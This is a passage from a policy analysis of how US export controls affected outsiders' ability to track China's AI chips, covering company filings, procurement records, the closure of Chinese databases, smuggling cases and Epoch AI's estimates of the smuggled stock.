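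He did say that Huawei had delivered more than 300 of its largest systems, each of which holds up to 384 chips. That implies up to about 115,000 chips. Three months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei with Nvidia using the companies' own performance figures, but had to rely on outside estimates for production.

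Most of what outsiders know about the foreign parts in Huawei's chips comes from people who took the chips apart. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in an Ascend 910B, although the Entity List rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025. In March 2025, CSIS relayed an estimate from government officials that Huawei had received more than 2 million of these dies. A 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for at most a million chips.

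TechInsights later found TSMC dies in the 910C too, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Reuters had reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory ahead of new American restrictions, which came that December. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China had accumulated 13 million stacks of memory. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

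Huawei has an obvious reason not to discuss dies that it obtained through a front company. It is probably silent about memory mainly because China struggles to make high-bandwidth memory, and an official who knew the size of Huawei's stockpile could estimate when it would run short. Daley thought monitors might discover this kind of bottleneck. Huawei also faces little pressure to publish, because its employees own it and its shares don't trade on an exchange.

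### What the filings leave out

Publicly traded companies have to disclose more. Cambricon, an AI chip designer in Beijing, listed in Shanghai in 2020. In its prospectus, it warned investors that it bought its wafers mainly from TSMC and its design tools from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. BIS put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022. In later annual reports, the equivalent warning mentions the company's place on the Entity List but describes suppliers only by type, such as wafer factories and packaging companies.

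Cambricon's disclosures before and after it was added to the US Entity List offer one of the clearest comparisons available, because the company was in the same business and had the same duty to warn investors in both periods. The listing cut it off from TSMC's advanced production, so it had to find another factory, which would itself be at risk if American officials identified it. Cambricon had less commercial reason to hide the factory's name, since its competitors already know which few factories could do the work.

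Missing customer names are much weaker evidence. One unnamed customer provided about 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, but Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers either. Two of them, identified only by letters, accounted for 39% of its revenue in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia does name its main suppliers, including TSMC and the makers of its memory. The two companies therefore differ in what they disclose about suppliers, as we would expect from the disclosure rule.

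The prospectus of Biren, a chip designer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, refers to its main customers and suppliers by letter instead of by name. Companies with no reason to fear sanctions also do this in Hong Kong, so the practice alone doesn't show that Biren withheld the names because it had been on the Entity List since October 2023.

Chinese securities rules let companies withhold commercial secrets if disclosure would seriously harm them or their business partners. A company can use this exemption to hide a good price from a competitor or to protect a factory from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It would give the same reason in both cases, so readers of the filings can't tell which purpose it had.

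### What investors hear about chip supplies

Large Chinese internet companies have often talked to investors about their chips. In November 2023, a month after the United States restricted the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. He thought it had enough H800s to develop at least two more generations of its AI model. Baidu said the same month that its reserves would last a year or two. Alibaba cancelled the planned spin-off of its cloud business and blamed uncertainty caused by the chip rules.

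The companies have also discussed shortages. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because the supply of AI chips was limited. These companies evidently thought it safe to discuss hardware they had bought legally when their share prices depended on it.

Chinese companies rarely gave numbers, at least for American chips. Baidu did announce in April 2025 that it had built a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips. The most useful figures for the H20 came from its seller, Nvidia, which told shareholders that it had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the new licence requirement stopped shipments. The Information had reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of that year.

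American companies don't routinely publish inventories either. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and xAI has advertised the size of its Colossus computer. Most others report how much they spend, and analysts estimate what they bought. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought about 485,000 Hopper chips, and ByteDance and Tencent bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips each.

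American model papers vary just as much. Meta reported training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100 chips. OpenAI left the hardware, training computation and model size out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety, though it had no export controls to fear. If a Chinese company published as little about a model, that alone would not show that sanctions were the cause.

Chinese developers have often disclosed which chips they used. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had used Western hardware. It would have been very difficult to count this if most developers had hidden their chips. The export controls seem to explain little of the secrecy about how many chips a company owns, since American companies usually keep their totals private too. The controls better explain why Cambricon stopped naming its factory and why DeepSeek, which still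 publishes its models and methods, no longer says which chips it trained them on.

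## Procurement notices and other public records, and their closure

Chinese companies can mostly choose what to disclose about their chips, but universities, state institutes and military units have less choice when they buy through public tenders, because they have to announce what they want before suppliers can bid. Outsiders have used these procurement notices to learn which Chinese organisations still want restricted chips, and sometimes who sells to them. Since late 2022, many Chinese records have become harder for foreigners to access, and American research based on those records may be part of the reason.

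### What each kind of record can establish

A purchase usually begins with a tender, in which the buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. A tender shows only demand, since nobody may bid or the buyer may settle for a different product. An award notice, which names the winning supplier and usually the price, is better evidence. According to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), Chinese public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Even so, an award does not prove that the chips were delivered, and it rarely reveals where they came from.

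Rental contracts are harder to interpret. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, awarded two seven-month contracts in January 2026, each for access to servers with eight H200s. The records don't give the servers' location. Other customers could rent the same servers before or after, so an analyst who added up rental contracts might count some chips several times.

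Customs data can help trace the route that restricted chips take. In an investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS, an American research organisation that studies illicit networks, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that would contain them. It then searched trade records and found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had also exported similar hardware. This suggests that the company was a middleman, though it doesn't prove that the same servers went in and out. Customs data depend on what shippers declare, so they won't reveal servers that a smuggler has labelled as something else.

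Company registers list a firm's owners, managers and line of business, so researchers can find out who is behind an obscure supplier. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes suppliers with a single employee and firms that switched in a day from trading food to selling AI chips.

All these sources share a large gap because private companies don't have to advertise their purchases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies held about 80% of the AI computing power in its worldwide dataset by 2025. Procurement notices are therefore much better for identifying particular buyers than for estimating how many chips China has.

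### Military requests for Nvidia chips

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported in April 2026 that the Chinese military had published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published the article two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten the chip controls.

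Their evidence comes from a larger project on military purchasing. For an earlier report in the series, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) assembled more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a bigger collection using keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

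In May 2025, a military laboratory requested 16 H100s to support electromagnetic and infrared modelling with Chinese language models. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with H20s for simulations. In July 2024, a military unit sought 10 million core-hours on an outside supplier's supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide V100s or A100s. Because the unit was seeking computing time rather than hardware, export officials would have had no shipment to it to intercept.

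McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge they can't tell how widely the military uses American chips. Many of the documents require Chinese technology instead. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied were for small projects with short deadlines. A large military AI cluster, if one exists, could easily be missing from it.

WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from a longer period, 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of the records name an accelerator model. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These are counts of records, and one record may cover one chip or hundreds. Some of the A100 records may also date from before the United States restricted the chip in 2022.

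The failed tenders are also evidence that the controls made chips scarcer for the military. WireScreen found buyers who could not get what they had asked for and suppliers who had run short. It also found units trying to put Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic. A search for Nvidia's product names could miss such a purchase.

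Nvidia replied that the quantities are tiny. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. This is a good argument against the military training leading models on chips from these tenders, but a weaker one against it running existing models. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted to use a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fits in the memory of two H100s.

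### Restricted chips in university contracts

C4ADS (2026) combined all three kinds of record in *Covert Compute*, a report published in September. In Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. In the trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, so a typical one probably contained one server or a few. The corporate records concerned the ownership of Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in Singapore.

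C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* contains examples of varying strength. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that the company register linked to the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards in a tender it had not yet awarded. Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment in a single lot with storage and a Huawei server. Bundles like this make restricted items hard to spot and price.

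C4ADS argues that its totals almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the documents name. This must be right, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and the 56 chips are less than one in 10,000 of that. But we can't work out the size of the undercount from the contracts, because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips goes to public buyers or how often those buyers name the model.

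Baptista's review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 suggests that the trade has continued. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school paid 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) for two H200s. The university is blacklisted, which would normally rule out a licence, so the two chips might have been smuggled or diverted from a licensed sale to another buyer, but the record doesn't show which.

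### Why buyers advertise what they are not supposed to have

These notices are some evidence against the theory that owners hide illegally obtained chips most carefully. Northwestern Polytechnical posted its H200 purchase on its own website and named the supplier. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports on another blacklisted buyer, one of the national centres the United States listed in 2021.

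The disclosure rule can still explain much of this openness. Publishing a tender also attracts bids, which a buyer may need more than secrecy. Probasco and colleagues think the military published such specific requests partly to attract commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. Buying the chips was not a crime in China, and Northwestern Polytechnical had little left to lose from disclosure because it had been on the Entity List since 2001. Suppliers have more to fear, but buyers write the notices, and if the US government blacklists a small reseller, another can replace it.

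The Wire China found that some official procurement data conceal the purchaser's name, which generally means the buyer is a sensitive organisation under state control. Military secrecy alone could explain this, even without export controls.

### How foreign access narrowed

In June 2022 CSET published a policy brief by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu. *Silicon Twist* used thousands of purchasing records to study the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips, and described steps the US government could take to cut off that access, as Bloomberg reports. BIS issued its first broad chip controls that October. The timing doesn't prove that the brief influenced the controls, but a Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that public tenders were helping Washington write its rules.

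Foreign access to Chinese data began to shrink soon afterwards. In late 2022 Wind, China's biggest financial data provider, told some customers that it was limiting access from outside the country, according to Zhu and Xie (2023), in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people who had consulted with Chinese authorities, reported that in March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told data providers to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote the story at length in *China’s Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*.

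On 1 April CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, closed its collections of theses, conference papers, yearbooks and census data to foreign users, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*. That month the company database Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number. Foreigners could no longer easily check older reports that cited Qichacha, including some by C4ADS and a US congressional commission, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

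Bloomberg (2023) found that by early May, users outside mainland China could not open company registration data from the providers Wind, Qichacha or TianYanCha. More than ten foreign customers of Wind said they could still use its other data.

The closure also made it harder for American companies to obey the export rules. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) explains that they need Chinese ownership and procurement records to find out who they are dealing with. The closure would matter even more if BIS revived the Affiliates Rule, which restricts exports based on who owns the customer.

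### Whether American research was the reason

Data providers gave legal reasons for restricting access. Wind cited "compliance" when it declined to renew some foreign subscriptions, according to beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box*. A Wind salesperson told a user in Hong Kong that the law on cross-border data transfers prevented access to shareholding information, according to a Reuters story carried by WMBD.

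The claim that American research was partly responsible comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. They named *Silicon Twist*, CSET's catalogue of Chinese programmes for recruiting scientists, and work by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Some Chinese officials complained that think tanks had mined open data to justify a harder American policy, including restrictions on technology sales. CSET confirmed in a statement that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, but its spokeswoman told Bloomberg that it did not know what had prompted the restrictions.

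China had other reasons to restrict the data. Its Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, and the data export rules that Wind cited followed on 1 September 2022, according to IAPP's *China's largest financial data provider restricts offshore access*. According to China Media Project, the regulator had also opened a security review of the academic database CNKI over personal information and what it called "important data". It later fined CNKI for privacy breaches. In Times Higher Education's *Chinese academic database fined over privacy breaches*, Björn Alpermann, a China scholar at Würzburg University, suggested that if privacy was the real concern, foreign users should at least get back the access they had before the fine.

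In April 2023 China also widened its anti-espionage law, and around the same time the authorities targeted the local offices of the consultancies Bain, Mintz and Capvision. None of those firms was mainly tracking AI chips. Foreigners also lost access to census tables, which are no help in tracking chips. A general campaign over data and national security would probably have closed many of the databases even if *Silicon Twist* had never been published. Research on chips may have drawn officials' attention to procurement records, so the export controls plausibly account for part of the closure, though the evidence for this comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

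### Researchers who hide their own sources

The closure was far from complete. The military published many of the requests in CSET's collection after the regulator's March 2023 notice, and Baptista could still read university contracts in November 2026. Schneider and Zhang had predicted something like this, reasoning that the Chinese state has to keep informing a large domestic audience to govern.

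Readers have lost more access to the records than the researchers who collect them have. Probasco and colleagues quote military requests without citing the individual documents, because the requests are no longer online and the material is sensitive. They invite readers to contact them about sources. C4ADS's fact sheet likewise cites the organisation's own data holdings for three of its four examples, and offers the data on request.

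In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and his colleagues went further and redacted their whole approach to finding Chinese systems, along with the names of the published compilations they had used. They also avoided details that could identify the systems. They called this a precaution to preserve their sources, since Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. Readers have to write to them to request the method.

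Their data suggest that Chinese secrecy had not yet stopped this kind of search from working. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022 but more again for 2024, and the share of China's computing power they covered stayed within the same range. That share depends on a single estimate of China's total, from the market research firm IDC. They also found that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, so a dataset can cover a steady share of total computing power while containing less detail about the hardware.

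The redactions make it harder for a Chinese owner to work out which web page revealed a machine. They also prevent ordinary readers from checking whether the researchers misread a page, counted a machine twice or mistook a tender for a purchase. Members of Congress could cite McFaul and Bresnick's figure of "hundreds" of military requests in a debate about export controls, but readers can't fully check that figure either, because the article describes only a few of the documents behind it.

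## Smuggling cases and estimates of the hidden stock

Researchers have found dozens of restricted chips in Chinese procurement notices. Court cases and press investigations involve much larger quantities, and analysts have used these sources to estimate how many smuggled chips China holds in total.

Smuggled chips are harder to count than lawfully sold ones, even if the owners of both disclose equally little. When Nvidia sells chips to China lawfully, it knows roughly how many, and outsiders can usually get some idea from its accounts. Those accounts record a smuggled chip as a sale to some other country. The controls therefore affect what outsiders can learn from sellers as well as what Chinese owners are willing to tell them.

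### The two largest cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth reached China illegally within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the company's servers ended up in China, but give no figure.

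Epoch AI converts the intermediary's $2.5 billion of purchases into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the $510 million would be around 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. Only the $510 million figure is a specific claim about what arrived.

One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts that included conspiring to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but much weaker evidence of its size, since conspiracy is a crime whatever the quantity. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, pleaded not guilty, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive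 when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

The second case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and the evidence is weaker. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This leaves roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Most seem to be Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s, so they amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

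A gap in an inventory doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a site, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully to somebody else. Both totals are approximate. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows the export rules.

American officials spoke publicly about the Megaspeed case in November 2026. They had been investigating since 2024 and had checked the company in person in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, according to The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed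 or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026).

On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The notice cites a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that it does not say any diversion took place. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the listing followed weeks of political pressure, during which members of Congress demanded it and the Treasury Secretary publicly blamed the Commerce Secretary for the delay. The listing is therefore weak evidence that officials had found the missing chips.

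Megaspeed itself may provide better evidence. Shortly before the listing, it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes serial numbers and locations, outsiders could learn whether the 50,000 chips are missing.

### What the smaller cases add

The table below lists the cases in Epoch AI's database and what public reports showed about their legal status as of early December 2026.

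| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty; total alleged |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Criminal investigation; company denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | Alleged |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | About 5,600 | Charged with fraud in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Quantity taken from a plea deal |
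| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | Alleged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 | 126 | Quantity given by prosecutors in court |
| Five brokers and small sellers | About 9,300 | About 9,200 | Described by journalists |

The database contains about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power, and nobody has proved the quantity in either case. Hao Global's is the only quantity in the table that rests on a plea deal, and it is about 1% of the chips.

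Epoch AI leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed. In the Florida case, for example, its database includes the 400 A100s that prosecutors said had reached China, but not the 50 H200s and ten supercomputers that law enforcement stopped. Gerut describes another group that allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, so it added nothing to the stock in China.

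Several more cases have become public since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, as ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports. In November Singapore charged a fifth man in the investigation that also covers Li Ming, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. These servers would hold about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server, though some may already be in the database under another name.

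Malaysian customs officers also seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Malaysia intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two shipments are worth about 1% of what the Supermicro intermediary bought. None of the new cases with a published quantity is close in size to the two largest cases.

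### Estimating the total from diversions

Most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, so counting only the known cases would understate the total. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, one based on chips diverted from lawful supply chains and the other on sales inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should be roughly equal.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents and reduces them in two steps. Epoch AI first uses ranges for the largest cases, assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers and between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips reached China. It then assumes that about 80% of what remains is accurate, to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

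The last step divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that officials or journalists have noticed. If they have noticed a quarter of it, this step multiplies the result by four. Epoch AI runs the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating it thousands of times with different random values for each uncertain number. The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

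The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on estimates for other hidden crimes, such as tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments.

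Epoch AI's medians imply that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China, since a quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000. The next table divides both 130,000 and 282,000 by different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total if 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
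| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

The estimated total varies by a factor of eight across the range of assumed detection rates, but it only about doubles if one believes all the allegations instead of fewer than half of them.

A rate of 25% implies that about 400,000 H100-equivalents reached China without anyone noticing. That would take almost three more operations as large as the one alleged in the Supermicro case, or about 70 the size of Li Ming's. Dozens of medium-sized operations seem more plausible than three more very large ones, because a very large buyer attracts attention. Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments to the intermediary as its purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

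A low detection rate is also more plausible for recent smuggling than for smuggling in general, because investigations are slow. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export enforcement, told Gerut that most cases take years to develop. Some chips smuggled in 2025 may not appear in an indictment until 2028, so investigators could eventually discover a much larger share than they had found by April 2026.

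The same multiplication makes the estimate sensitive to a single case. At the midpoint of each range, Megaspeed accounts for more than a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI treats as diverted. If the census found all 50,000 chips outside China, the diversion estimate would fall by a similar proportion, unless Epoch AI also changed its view of how much smuggling goes undetected.

### Estimating the total from resale

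Selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, so dealers advertise and some have talked to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on more than 70 distributors and was in direct contact with 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One dealer described an order for 2,000 chips, while many others handled dozens a month.

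The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Both ranges come from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters might find, and that buyers arrange the rest privately. Dividing by 0.82 to include these private deals gives around 145,000 chips. The full simulation gives a higher figure because a few very large dealers can sell as many chips as all the small ones together.

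Fewer reporters counted dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped H20 sales. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in those months, and that a single company may have sold about $400 million of them.

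The resale method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This estimate is less certain than the diversion estimate because it is the product of two poorly known numbers. Dealers may also exaggerate their sales to impress customers, and several may offer the same batch of chips.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the one based on diversions because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

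The median is close to the resale figure even though that figure has the smaller weight. Each run of the simulation averages one random value from each method. Both methods occasionally produce very large values, and a large value from either can pull up the average, so the median of the averages is higher than an average of the two medians.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify. The combined estimate's lower end is 290,000, above the lower ends of both methods (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging often cancels errors when they are unrelated, but these two methods share some evidence. Five of the cases in the database count as both diversion and resale, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips the Financial Times saw on sale may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. If both methods rely on the same exaggerated story, averaging them won't remove the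 error. An interval from about 200,000 to 2 million would be more cautious.

The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so it would not include any Blackwells that DeepSeek used abroad.

### The earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates gave similar results. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. The table shows the medians as Epoch AI compares them, with the earlier estimate taken from CNAS for 2024 and from ChinaTalk for 2025.

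| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher than the earlier estimates in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more powerful chips. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, based on the Supermicro indictment and on dealers who told the Financial Times that the B200 was the most popular chip and the easiest to find. Its conversions imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

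The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale method uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market in 2024, all three are wrong in the same direction. Only the diversion method is a mostly separate check.

### The smuggled share of China's AI computing

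Estimating the smuggled share of China's AI chips also requires an estimate of the computing power China has obtained lawfully or made itself. Epoch AI describes the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled as a quarter of that amount, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful and domestic sources.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Legal and domestic | China's total | Smuggled share |
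|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.2 million | 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 1.2 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

Smuggled chips may have provided from about a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the entire legal and domestic stock.

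The legal and domestic stock is uncertain too, mainly because of Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler's estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 would equal about 160,000 H100s if all were 910Cs, which each have roughly four-fifths of an H100's computing power. The dies that Huawei reportedly received from TSMC would be enough for up to 800,000 H100-equivalents. The first figure is a year's production and the second a stockpile of parts, but the gap between them illustrates how uncertain Huawei's contribution is to outsiders. The median smuggled share would rise to 45% if the legal and domestic stock were 800,000 H100-equivalents, and fall to 25% if it were 2 million.

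An estimate by the market research firm IDC offers a partial check on China's total. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, IDC put China's 16-bit computing power at 725 exaflops at the end of 2024, equal to about 730,000 H100s, after growth of 74% that year. Another year at the same rate would bring it to almost 1.3 million H100s by the end of 2025. If IDC left out smuggled chips, that is close to the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's comparison implies for legal and domestic chips. If IDC counted them, the extrapolated figure is about a third below Epoch AI's full estimate of 1.9 million.

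The share may have changed since then. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, and Huawei has continued to make Ascends, which both add to the lawful stock. Epoch AI thought the exposure of several large operations might slow smuggling. But enforcement could also have pushed the trade towards smaller operations that are harder to notice, in which case fewer large cases would not mean fewer smuggled chips.

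### Did Chinese computing become harder to find?

The evidence so far suggests that the controls created a large hidden stock. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides the best evidence that the controls did not make Chinese computing as a whole much harder to observe. Konstantin Pilz and his colleagues collected public information on about 500 of the world's leading AI systems and estimated how much of the total they had found.

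For China they compared the combined speed of the systems in their dataset with IDC's national totals.

| End of year | Chinese 16-bit computing power in the dataset (exaflops) | IDC's total (exaflops) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

If the controls had made Chinese owners much more secretive, coverage should have fallen after October 2022. It fell slightly in 2023 but then doubled. The researchers also think they found about the same share of American computing power as of Chinese, even though American owners had no export controls to fear. They believe American sanctions led China to release less information, but conclude that this had little effect on their data.

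This seriously challenges the idea that sanctions have a large effect, because it measures what outsiders found instead of relying on a few companies that changed their behaviour. But it has several weaknesses.

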